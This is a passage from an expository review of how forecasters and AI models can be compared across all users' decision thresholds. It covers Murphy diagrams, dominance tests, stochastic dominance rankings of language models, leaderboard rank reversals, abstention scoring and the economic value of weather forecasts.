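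The paper looks closely at two comparisons in which the usual scores gave no clear answer:

| Event | Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Gap over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on one day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215, at t = 0.65 |
| Rain on one day | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082, at t = 0.23 |
| Bitcoin up $100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118, at t = 0.67 |
| Bitcoin up $100 | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042, at t = 0.37 |

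For rain, Gemini had the better Brier score and Qwen the better calibration error. For Bitcoin, Gemini and GPT-4o mini nearly tied on both. In both comparisons, the gap in Gemini's favor was much larger than the gap in the other model's favor. The paper attributes this to forecasts that put users on the wrong side of their threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, 82% of Gemini's rain forecasts were on the same side as the true frequency for that forecast, compared with 60% of Qwen's. At 0.67, the Bitcoin figures were 75% for Gemini and 34% for GPT-4o mini.

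The gap shows that the models have advantages at different thresholds, which cancel out in their nearly equal Brier scores. It doesn't settle which model is better, because the curves still cross. For example, someone who takes an umbrella at a 23% chance of rain would do better with Qwen. The forecasts were also not very good, since always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than Qwen's score on rain and both models' scores on Bitcoin.

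The paper gives error bars for the Brier scores and calibration errors but not for the gaps. The Bitcoin prices cover about 400 days. If two models lead a user to different actions on half of those days, chance alone can easily move a gap by 0.07 in either direction. The true gap for GPT-4o mini, measured at 0.042, could then be zero, in which case Gemini might dominate it.

### When recalibration makes a forecast less useful

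Perfect recalibration would remove calibration errors, which are as large as 0.36, without hurting any user, because a perfectly recalibrated forecast dominates the original. But a developer has to learn the correction from a limited number of cases, so actual recalibration could leave some users worse off. The paper tested six common methods by fitting each on 45% of the data and using the other 55% to measure the gap of the original forecasts over the recalibrated ones, which is the most that any user could lose from the change.

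Temperature scaling did worst, with at least one user losing more than 0.05 in nearly half of the 40 combinations of model and event. Histogram binning caused a loss of that size in roughly 30% of them. Scaling-binning, a hybrid, was the most reliable, and Bayesian binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling came in between.

The way the methods work suggests why. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same number, so it can only push all forecasts towards 50% or all of them away from it. With a divisor of 2, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. If the model was overconfident about rain but right about dry days, the correction improves the high forecasts but makes the low ones worse, and users with thresholds between 10% and 25% start carrying umbrellas unnecessarily. Histogram binning sorts the forecasts into a few bins and gives every case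 in a bin the same probability. This discards information, which hurts any user whose threshold fell between forecasts that now share a bin.

The paper's remedy is to penalise the gap directly while fitting the correction. This made temperature scaling less harmful at every tolerance, but helped Platt scaling and scaling-binning only at some. The Bitcoin test sets had only about 220 days, so some of the apparent harm may again be noise. Still, a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee that every user is better off.

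### What a sample can say at each threshold

Sampling error affects some thresholds much more than others. If the 100 cases in the running example are a random sample, the difference in loss between A and B has the following 95% confidence intervals:

| Threshold | A's loss minus B's, per 100 cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| 0.5 | −5.0 | −7.9 to −2.1 |

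A hundred cases are enough to show that B is better at 0.05 and A at 0.5, so the rank reversal is real. They are too few to show which model is better at 0.2, even though the difference in the sample is larger there than at 0.05. At 0.05 the models differ only in 60 false alarms, which each carry little weight. At 0.2 the result depends on ten misses weighted 0.8 each, and another sample could easily contain six or fourteen.

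A curve that lies below another throughout a sample doesn't prove dominance, because the true curves might cross where the sample happened to favour one model. A crossing in the sample doesn't disprove dominance either, if the curves are close together there.

Ehm and colleagues draw 95% bands around the difference between two loss curves. At each threshold, they compute the average difference and its standard error, which they adjust because forecast errors in successive periods tend to be similar. They apply this method to two pairs of economic forecasts.

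The first pair is forecasts of US consumer price inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, covering 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. Each forecast is an inflation rate instead of a probability, so the threshold is also an inflation rate. A user acts if the forecast exceeds the threshold, and the loss from a wrong decision grows with the gap between the threshold and actual inflation.

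The 32 years of data don't show that either survey is better for anyone, because the bands are wide and include zero at every threshold. The two curves do cross prominently, which looks like the rank reversal between the clinic and the surgeon. In these data, the professionals do better at low thresholds and the consumers do better at high ones, perhaps because inflation was high until 1992 and the consumers' forecasts matched it better.

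The second pair comes from the recession forecasts described earlier. The professionals had a lower loss than the statistical model at every threshold, but the bands exclude zero only at low thresholds. Part of the professionals' advantage came from news from the current quarter, which the statistical model did not have. That news matters less for forecasts further ahead, and the model does relatively better on them.

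Models are hardest to compare at very low and very high thresholds, because the result depends on so few cases. For a user with a threshold of 0.01, one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. If one model has one fewer miss than another in 1,000 cases but raises 90 more false alarms, it is still better for this user, because the avoided miss counts for 0.99 and the extra false alarms for 0.90. That result depends on a single case. The confidence band is also unreliable here, because its width depends on the same case.

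### Testing every threshold at once

A 95% band of this kind is pointwise, so it has a 5% chance of error at each threshold separately. Someone who scans the whole diagram for a place where the band excludes zero runs a larger risk. With 20 independent thresholds and two equally good forecasts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, but it is hard to judge from the diagram. With pointwise bands, a reader can also miss a difference that is too small to stand out at any one threshold but appears at many.

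A joint test gives one answer for all thresholds. Ehm and Krüger test the hypothesis that forecast 1 dominates forecast 2. They subtract forecast 2's loss curve from forecast 1's and measure the area under the difference where forecast 1 does worse. If forecast 1 dominates, this area should be small.

To find out how large an area luck could produce, they swap the two forecasts' labels in each period with probability one half, at all thresholds together. They then recalculate the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger area than the real data. Because each swap moves a whole curve, the shuffles preserve the connections between thresholds that make pointwise bands hard to interpret. A second version of the test squares the differences first, which gives more weight to large ones.

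For the recession forecasts, the test rejects the hypothesis that the statistical model dominates the professionals, with p-values of 0.010 and 0.002 for the two versions. It does not reject the hypothesis that the professionals dominate the statistical model (p-values of 0.987 and 0.986).

The theory behind the test is incomplete. If the two forecasts are equally good in every period, swapping their names makes no systematic difference, and the test has the right error rate in large samples. If they are equally good only on average, with one better in booms and the other in slumps, the test's validity depends on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjecture but could not prove. In their simulations with 200 periods, the test wrongly rejected dominance about 5% of the time when the forecasts were equally good, as it should, and less often when forecast 1 was better.

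Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, also take dominance as the starting hypothesis but build the test from pointwise results. They first test whether the supposedly dominated forecast is better at each of a grid of thresholds (50 in their simulations). They then swap the forecasts' names at random, as Ehm and Krüger do, and record how small the smallest of these p-values tends to be by chance. They reject dominance only if the smallest p-value from the real data is unusually small by comparison. In their simulations, this keeps the chance of even one false rejection near 5%. They also leave a formal proof for later work.

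They applied the test to forecasts of how bad the worst days on a stock market would be, from 2006 to 2016. One model used price movements during the day and the other only closing prices. The table shows their p-values next to those for the recession forecasts:

| First forecast against second | Test | "First dominates" | "Second dominates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession: professionals, statistical model | Ehm and Krüger | 0.987 | 0.010 |
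| US shares (S&P 500): daytime prices, closing prices | Ziegel and colleagues | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| German shares (DAX): daytime prices, closing prices | Ziegel and colleagues | 0.924 | 0.174 |

For US shares, as for recessions, the data rule out dominance in one direction only. For German shares they rule out neither direction, even with almost 2,500 trading days. Each model can dominate the other only if the two are equally good at every threshold, so the difference is probably just too small for the data to detect. If a test rejected both directions, it would show that the curves really cross and that users have reason to disagree about which model is better.

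None of these results proves dominance. A p-value of 0.998 means the data contain no sign of a threshold where the first forecast is worse, but a small sample might contain no sign of one even if it exists. Testing the opposite hypothesis, that dominance fails somewhere, would not help much, because rejecting it would require convincing evidence at every threshold, including the extreme ones where few cases affect the comparison and the two curves nearly coincide.

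It is more practical to ask whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter at the thresholds real users have. Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an old one. For users with thresholds between 5% and 20% who are choosing between A and B, the evidence for B is weakest at 20%. The interval there allows for A being better by 1.2 per 100 cases, which is a gap of 0.024. If a loss of that size is too small to matter, 100 cases are enough to recommend B to all of these users.

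## What replaces the curve when the output is not a single probability?

A Murphy diagram covers every user because its users all need the same probability and differ only in their thresholds. Other models forecast a quantity such as the height of a river, assign probabilities to three or more outcomes, or write text. One curve is still enough for quantities but not for three or more outcomes, and text needs a different kind of comparison.

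### Forecasts of a quantity

Suppose a model forecasts the highest level a river will reach, and people on the bank put out sandbags when the forecast is above their doorstep. One number can't show how sure the model is, so the forecaster has to say what the number means. It could be a 90% quantile, which is a level the river has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Someone who follows that forecast puts out sandbags whenever the chance of a flood at her doorstep is more than 10%.

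For a forecast x of the quantile at level α (here 0.9), an outcome y and a doorstep at height θ, the elementary score is

S(x, y) = 1 − α if y ≤ θ < x (a false alarm), and α if x ≤ θ < y (a miss).

Otherwise it is zero. This is the threshold loss of a user with t = 1 − α, for the event that the river rises above θ. Users of a yes-or-no forecast all care about the same event but differ in how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm. For a quantile forecast, α fixes that ratio, and users differ in θ, the height of their doorsteps. The 90% quantile is for people who consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who considers it only twice as bad needs the 67% quantile.

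Ehm and colleagues describe the same choice as a bet. A bettor who stakes $1 on the outcome exceeding θ receives $10 if it does. The bet is worth taking when the chance of winning is above 10%, which is when the 90% quantile is above θ. Compared with someone who knew the outcome, she is $1 worse off if she takes a losing bet and $9 worse off if she passes up a winning one.

Every score that rewards honest reporting of a quantile is a weighted average of these elementary scores. Equal weights on all values of θ give the usual quantile loss, which is α(y − x) when the forecast is too low and (1 − α)(x − y) when it is too high.

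Forecasts of a mean work in the same way, except that the size of the error matters, as it did for the inflation forecasts. Ehm and colleagues imagine an investor who can pay θ for an unknown revenue y. She should invest if the mean of y is above θ. Adding up such investors' losses, with equal weight on every θ, gives the squared error. If the state takes half of any profit and she can't deduct losses, she should invest only if the expected profit before tax is more than twice the expected loss. She then needs a forecast of an expectile, a relative of the mean, instead of the mean itself.

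The Murphy diagram for a quantity has θ on its horizontal axis, in units such as metres or dollars, and shows dominance in the same way as before. For quantiles, it is enough to compare the curves at the forecasts and outcomes in the data. Ehm and colleagues did this for 5,136 hourly forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Two methods gave 90% quantiles, and the wind speed stayed within them 89.7% and 90.9% of the time, both close to the intended 90%. The more elaborate method set a tighter limit, with quantiles averaging 9.2 metres per second compared with 9.7 for the simpler method, and it also did better on the Murphy diagram.

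### Before six months or after seven

Users can still disagree about which model is better. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates 10,000 products whose lifetimes consist of three independent stages, lasting three, two and one months on average. Five forecasters predict when each product will fail. They differ in how many stages they have observed and whether they are right about the rest.

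| Forecaster | Stages observed | Error | Score to 6 months | Score to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | First two | None | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | First two | Expects the last stage to take half a month | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | First two | Expects the last stage to take three months | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Muli | First | None | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Lucy | None | None | 0.627 | 1.339 |

The score is the sum of the Brier scores for predicting whether a product will fail by each date up to the limit, and lower is better. Hannah, who knows the most and makes no mistakes, is best at every date. Omar is better than Muli for dates up to about six and a half months, and Muli is better beyond seven. At four months, Omar can be certain that 63% of the products are still working, because their first two stages last longer than that. Muli can be certain of this for only 24%. By ten months, Omar's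 extra knowledge rules out failure for only 3% of products, while his tendency to overestimate how long products last affects his predictions for all the others.

The Brier score at each date averages over all cost ratios, so this comparison doesn't show that every user with an early date should prefer Omar. Comparing quantiles is stricter. Some engineers might replace a product only if they are at least 90% sure that it will fail before the next service. With 90% quantiles, they do better with Omar than with Penny if the service is within about six months, and better with Penny if it is more than seven months away. Penny's error leads to needless replacements, which these engineers mind most. Omar's error leads them to leave failing products in place, which happens more often at later dates, when most products have failed.

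A test that stops after six months can compare forecasters only for users whose dates fall within those six months. It must also count the products that are still working. In an example from Taggart and colleagues, a tester looks after four months and scores only the roughly 21% of products that have already failed. Penny scores 0.237 and Hannah 0.315, so Penny looks better, although she has the same information as Hannah and misuses it. Such a test can't properly score forecasts of the mean lifetime. Two forecasts can agree on everything up to six months but have different means because they differ about later failures, for which the test has no data.

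Taggart and colleagues also compared two real systems that forecast when an Australian river would pass its flood levels within the next seven days. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions, the river did not reach the minor flood level in that time. One system had the better (lower) score at all three flood levels, for example 3.29 hours against 3.74 for minor floods. These scores are averages over dates and costs, so they do not establish dominance.

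### Three or more outcomes

A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. If we draw a Murphy diagram for each result, a model can have the lower curve in all three without dominating. For example, suppose the three results are equally common, and two calibrated models forecast 120 matches.

The favourites model gives one result a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, and each result is the favourite in 40 matches. The elimination model gives all three results 1/3 in 60 matches. In the other 60, it rules out one result and gives the other two 1/2 each. It rules out each result in 20 matches.

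The favourites model gives a home win a probability of 1/2 in 40 matches and 1/4 in 80. The elimination model gives it 1/2 in 40 matches, 1/3 in 60 and 0 in 20. Merging the elimination model's groups of 60 and 20 gives 80 matches with 20 home wins, which is the favourites model's group at 1/4. The elimination model therefore dominates on home wins, by the merging argument used earlier for model D, and by symmetry it also dominates on draws and away wins. Nobody who chooses between just two options does better with the favourites model, even if the options are backing the home side and backing the away side.

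But a bettor who has to name the result of every match does better with the favourites model. She is right in 60 of the 120 matches with that model, and in 50 with the elimination model (30 of the 60 where it rules out a result and 20 of the other 60).

This couldn't happen with a yes-or-no event, because there a user with many options, like the doctor who could send a patient home, test or treat, has the same losses as a collection of users with two options each. No such collection matches the bettor. A forecast for three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and a user's best attainable payoff is a surface above it. For a user with two options, this surface has one straight fold that runs right across the triangle. The bettor's surface has three folds that meet and end at the center, where all three results are equally likely. When surfaces are added with positive weights, no fold can cancel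 any part of another, so surfaces whose folds cross the whole triangle can't add up to one whose folds end at the center.

The bettor is therefore a basic type of user herself, and there are far too many basic types for a short list or a single curve to represent every user. Proper scoring rules for three or more outcomes correspond to convex functions of two or more variables. As Ehm and colleagues explain, Søren Johansen in 1974 and E. M. Bronshtein in 1978 proved that the extreme members of this class, which are not mixtures of other members, are dense in it. This means that for any scoring rule, some extreme rule is as close to it as we like.

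Several checks remain possible:

- A higher curve in any one of the three diagrams is enough to rule out dominance. Lower curves in all three do not prove it.
- If the users' options and costs are known, a tester can calculate each user's losses directly.
- Blackwell's theorem holds for any number of outcomes. If both models are calibrated and give finitely many different forecasts, a computer can search for noise that turns one model's forecasts into the other's.
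- If the outcome is a quantity and users only ask whether it will exceed some level, two numbers describe each user: the level and the decision threshold. The curve then becomes a surface, and a model dominates for these users if its surface is nowhere higher.

Another option is to allow fewer scoring rules. For many forecasts with several parts, no breakdown into elementary scores exists. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) shows that one does exist if we allow only scores that improve whenever one part of the forecast moves closer to its true value while the others stay the same. The resulting dominance doesn't cover users whose losses behave differently.

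In *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures*, Fissler, Hlavinová and Rudloff (2019) consider a forecast that is the set of all ways of distributing capital among banks that would keep the financial system acceptably safe. Each possible distribution has its own yes-or-no question, whether that much capital would be enough, and its own elementary score. The Murphy diagram plots these scores over as many dimensions as there are banks, so with two banks it is a surface over a plane. They suspect, but do not prove, that the elementary scores generate every suitable score. They also call it a "rare situation" for one forecast to be better under all the elementary scores.

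### Results instead of forecasts

People who ask a model for an essay or a working program care how good the result is, and don't compare a probability with a threshold. A tester who can score each result for quality can compare two models by the distributions of their scores. Economists have long compared investments this way and call the method stochastic dominance.

Let F_A(x) be the share of model A's results with a score of x or less. A has first-order dominance over B if

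F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x.

A then falls short of a user's standard no more often than B does, whatever that standard is. Everyone who prefers higher quality does at least as well on average with A as with B, however much they value each extra point.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition, which compares the areas under these functions:

∫₋∞ˣ F_A(s) ds ≤ ∫₋∞ˣ F_B(s) ds for every x.

The area up to x equals the average shortfall from a target of x, where results above the target have zero shortfall. If the condition holds, A is at least as good for everyone who prefers higher quality and is averse to risk, meaning that each extra point is worth no more to them than the one before. Such a user's preferences can be written as a weighted sum of shortfalls from different targets, plus at most a straight line, so the targets correspond to the thresholds in a Murphy diagram.

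As an example, a steady model always scores 6 out of 10. An uneven model scores 9 with probability 0.6 and 2 otherwise, for a mean of 6.2. Neither has first-order dominance. The uneven model scores 4 or less 40% of the time and the steady model never does, but the steady model never gets above 7 and the uneven one does so 60% of the time. The average shortfalls are:

| Target | Steady model | Uneven model |
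|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The two columns change order at a target of about 8.7, so neither model has second-order dominance either. A cautious user who values each result at the square root of its score prefers the steady model, which has an average value of 2.45 compared with 2.37, but a user who cares only about the mean score prefers the uneven one. If the uneven model's good results scored 8 instead of 9, its mean would be 5.6, and the steady model would be better for every risk-averse user, though not for someone who needs at least a 7.

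A common shortcut is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean, but this can give the better model a lower score. A model that scores 5 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise is never worse than one that always scores 5. But its mean is 5.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so the shortcut gives it 4 and gives the constant model 5.

### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) ranked language models this way in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They scored 12 models' responses to 5,000 instructions on eight automatic measures of how well each response matched the expected answer. To combine the measures, they replaced each score with its percentile among all the models' responses, then took a weighted geometric mean of each response's eight percentiles.

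Since exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample, Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each pair of models is from it. For second-order dominance, they add up each model's scores from worst to best, keeping a running total. They square the differences between the two models' running totals and calculate what share of the sum of the squares comes from the places where the supposedly better model is behind. A share of zero means dominance. To rank all the models, they average each model's shares against all the others. They also test whether the differences could be due to chance.

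The steady model has a share of only 0.1% against the uneven one, so this method would rank it clearly first. The method suits cautious users, but it hides that anyone who cares only about the mean is better off with the uneven model. Exact second-order dominance would leave the two models unranked.

Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, then a common leaderboard metric. A win rate measures how often a model beats its rivals, but not how bad its failures are. The uneven model, for instance, beats the steady one 60% of the time. The second-order ranking agreed fairly well with one based on ChatGPT's scores for the same responses, with a Kendall's τ of 0.7 to 0.75. This is modest support, because ChatGPT was a substitute for human judges.

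A second experiment measured the toxicity of text from five open models. Each model completed about 20,000 prompts ten times. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set, with MosaicML's MPT 30B the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most. But the ranking depended on which texts the researchers scored. On the harmless prompts alone, Llama 2 7B was the least toxic. Falcon 40B was fourth when they scored only the completions, and second when they scored each prompt together with its completion. So a model that dominates over a whole set of tasks isn't necessarily better for a user who needs only some of them. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings themselves now matter only as a test of the method.

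### Several criteria at once

Like any average score, the weighted mean of eight measures favours some users over others, because of its weights. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) avoids weights. It treats each result as a list of scores, one for each criterion, and assumes only that a result is better if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. One model then dominates another if its average utility is at least as high for every way of valuing results that respects this order.

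That leaves many pairs of models unranked, so the method also uses the size of a difference on criteria where size has a meaning, such as accuracy. It uses only the order on the rest, such as a reader's rating from 1 to 5. If one improvement is at least as large as another on every criterion where size has a meaning, every user must value it at least as highly. This requirement excludes some users, and more pairs can be ranked because fewer users have to agree.

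A linear program can check for dominance. Its unknowns are the utilities of the different results, and its constraints are the requirements just described. It finds the utilities that minimize the first model's average advantage over the second. If that minimum is zero or greater, the first model dominates.

The steady and uneven models give a small example with one criterion and only three scores, 2, 6 and 9. If 2 has a utility of 0, 9 has a utility of 1 and 6 has a utility of u, then u is at least 0.5, because the step from 2 to 6 is larger than the step from 6 to 9 and so must be worth at least as much. The steady model has an average utility of u and the uneven model has 0.6. The steady model's advantage, u − 0.6, can be as low as −0.1 (when u is 0.5), and the uneven model's advantage, 0.6 − u, can be as low as −0.4 (when u is 1), so neither dominates.

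Suppose we add a third model whose results include every whole score from 2 to 9. Each one-point step must then add the same utility, so u is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the uneven model now dominates. The comparison no longer includes the cautious user, because every user must value the seventh point as much as the third. Treating a score as measurable is therefore a strong assumption about users.

The example also qualifies a claimed advantage of the method. Jansen and colleagues point out that adding a third model can reverse a ranking based on average ranks. In their illustration, one classifier beats another on three of five datasets and has the better average rank. A third classifier is then added, which ranks between them on the two datasets where the first one loses and above both on the other three. The second classifier now has a better average rank than the first. Jansen and colleagues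 argue that, with generalised dominance, the comparison of two classifiers doesn't depend on which others are included. That is true if the possible scores are fixed in advance. If the program uses only the scores that occur, adding a model can produce a ranking between two models that were previously unranked, as it did here, but it can't reverse a ranking.

Jansen and colleagues also provide a statistical test, which shuffles the results between the two classifiers much as the earlier tests of forecast dominance did. They tried it on seven simulated classifiers with two criteria. Ten of the 21 pairs had a true order, and the test recovered it at least as well as a rule that requires a significant difference on each criterion separately. The test's advantage grew with more datasets and larger differences. A significant result is good evidence of a difference but again does not prove dominance.

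Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to writing in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. For each of 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews texts, they compared the human continuation with five by the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Each of the five used a different decoding strategy, which is a rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Every continuation received an automatic score that combined measures of predictability, variety and coherence. Two of the researchers also each rated it from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from. The analysis used the size of the differences in the automatic score, but only the order of the ratings.

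Garces Arias and colleagues tested whether any of five decoding strategies was better than the human writers for every admissible user, and rejected this for all five at the 5% level. The conclusion is weak, because it means only that some users have reason to prefer the human text, not that most do. It is also fragile, since they calculate that it remains significant if one of the 50 prompts is unrepresentative, but not if two are.

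### The need for an agreed scale

All these methods assume some agreement among users about quality. First-order dominance needs the least, since users only have to rank results in the same order. Any change to the scores that keeps this order leaves the verdict unchanged. Second-order dominance also depends on the distances between scores. If the tester relabelled the uneven model's 9s as 8s, the answers and their order would stay the same, but the steady model would now dominate for risk-averse users. The percentiles that Nitsure and colleagues used also change the distances, so their cautious user is averse to low percentiles, which needn't be the same as being averse to bad answers.

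People may not even agree on which of two outputs is better. *L2-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models help with teaching a second language. With 1,000 tasks, each model's score has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. But when people judged responses against the benchmark's criteria, their agreement was only 0.362 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *L2-Bench* stresses that the narrow margins reflect only the choice of tasks, not this disagreement about quality. If two teachers would rank the same two lesson plans in opposite orders, a model can dominate on one teacher's scores but not on the other's.

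## How often do rankings of AI systems reverse from user to user?

Finding out how often users disagree about which of two real systems is better is harder than inventing an example, like the clinic and the surgeon. To establish a rank reversal, the data must support both the claim that one model is better for the first user and the claim that the other model is better for the second. Otherwise, the models may be too close to separate, and another sample of tasks could put them in the same order for everyone.

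Leaderboards for coding agents contain many such unresolved ties. SWE-bench Verified scores agents by how many of 500 real software issues, from 12 code repositories, they resolve. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed the public results. One leading agent resolved 79.2% of the issues and another 78.8%, a difference of two issues. If every repository counts equally, the scores become 76.8% and 78.0%, which reverses their order. The data don't show which agent is better for users with either mix of code, because the 95% intervals for the reweighted scores overlap heavily, running from 69.0% to 83.3% and from 69.4% to 84.6%.

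Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten in this way, and required a difference of at least 2 points. Five pairs had a clear winner, in one the winner depended on how much weight each repository got, and 39 were unresolved. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. Still, reweighting the repositories changed the gap between the two agents by at least 1 point in 38 of the 45 pairs, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard with close scores.

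There is no single figure for how often real rankings reverse. Most studies vary one thing at a time, such as the penalty for a wrong answer or the length of the output, and few sample users systematically.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A language model can decline to answer, and a user who would suffer from a wrong answer may prefer a model that declines more often. A scoring rule can reflect this by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

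p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The number t is again a decision threshold, and t/(1 − t) is the same factor that weighs false alarms in net benefit.

Suppose a bold model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A careful model gets 50 of them right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Bold model | Careful model |
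|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

The bold model is better only for thresholds below 1/4. A leaderboard that counts only right answers uses a threshold of zero, so it ranks models for people who don't mind wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.9, both models do worse than one that declines every question.

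*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale, with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. These are the weights in the threshold loss, which counts a wrong answer as a false alarm and a right answer that the model withheld as a miss. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that the two measures differ by a term that depends only on how many answers the model would get right. That term matters when we compare models. A model that would get every answer wrong and always declines has a threshold loss of zero, because it had no right answers to withhold. The scoring rule also gives it zero, but a model that would get some answers right can score higher.

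Commercial products seem to show such a reversal. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test of three systems that look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each system answered 1,000 factual questions three times.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
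| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Gemini has the most right answers, but OpenAI has the best score at every penalty from 1 to 9, which covers thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. In these scores, Do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer to 18 of the questions as wrong, even if it was true, because the documents did not contain the answer. This rule suits a company that wants answers only from its own files. It made 33 of Gemini's right answers count as wrong, compared with six of OpenAI's.

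For someone who only wants true answers, we can undo the rule. OpenAI then overtakes Gemini at a threshold of about 0.65 (a penalty of a little under 2), compared with about 0.35 under the rule. Between these two thresholds, Gemini is better for users who don't care where a true answer came from, and OpenAI is better for users who do.

The evidence for this reversal is suggestive but incomplete. At a penalty of 4, the difference between OpenAI and Gemini narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The three researchers, who work for CustomGPT.ai, instructed the OpenAI and Gemini systems to decline when the documents had no answer, but did not give their own company's product that instruction. The Gemini system also ran on one of Google's smaller, cheaper models.

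Telling a model the user's threshold did not solve the problem in Moon's tests of 12 versions of small open models, from four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated the rule with a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always declines. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the wording of the prompt affected how often these models declined far more than the threshold did.

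Moon also describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always declines. If a model gives everyone the same answers, its score falls in a straight line as the penalty grows, so the ranking of two such models can reverse only once. The ranking could reverse several times if the models adjust to the user.

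The same reasoning applies to people who hand whole tasks to an agent. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, an agent is worth using only on tasks it completes more than 80% of the time. Suppose agent P completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks, while agent Q completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks. P ranks higher for someone who has many long tasks and can tolerate failing half the time. Q ranks higher for someone who needs 80% reliability, because it can do tasks twice as long as P can at that rate.

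### Weather forecasts and the cost of protection

Weather forecasters have tested AI models against explicit costs. They plot a forecast's relative economic value against the user's decision threshold, which they call the cost–loss ratio. Relative economic value is what the forecast saves compared with always or never protecting, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single AI forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. One day ahead, the single forecast has value for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Users with a ratio of 0.03 or 0.7 gain only from the ensemble. The single forecast predicts only whether an event will happen, so all its users act on the same days, whatever their costs.

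The two forecasts differ here in how many users they help, but their ranking doesn't reverse. It may reverse at longer range. From the seventh day, the ensemble's value shifts towards users with low ratios, while for unusually high values the single forecast remains slightly useful to users with ratios above about 0.3. A calibrated ensemble shouldn't do worse than a single forecast made from the same information, so if this difference is real, recalibrating the ensemble might remove it.

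For extremes of rain, wind speed and air pressure, none of the models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) provides much value to users whose protection costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent. Someone who would pay for protection against a half-percent risk therefore has no strong reason to prefer one model over another.

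In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts for cities exposed to costly natural hazards. They assumed that losses grow when a forecast misses several events in a row, and that users lose trust after repeated false alarms. The value of a forecast depended on these assumptions as well as on the costs of protection and of the forecast itself. The Murphy diagram can't represent such users, because it adds up losses case by case. Two cities with the same cost-loss ratio could therefore prefer different forecasts if only one city can recover between floods.

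Testers' choices can also create a difference between models that has nothing to do with users. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) warns that AI models have an unfair advantage when testers score them with the same data or loss function that developers used to train them. The models' relative performance may also vary by region, period and type of weather, so a national average can hide which forecast is better for one valley.

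### A limit on length

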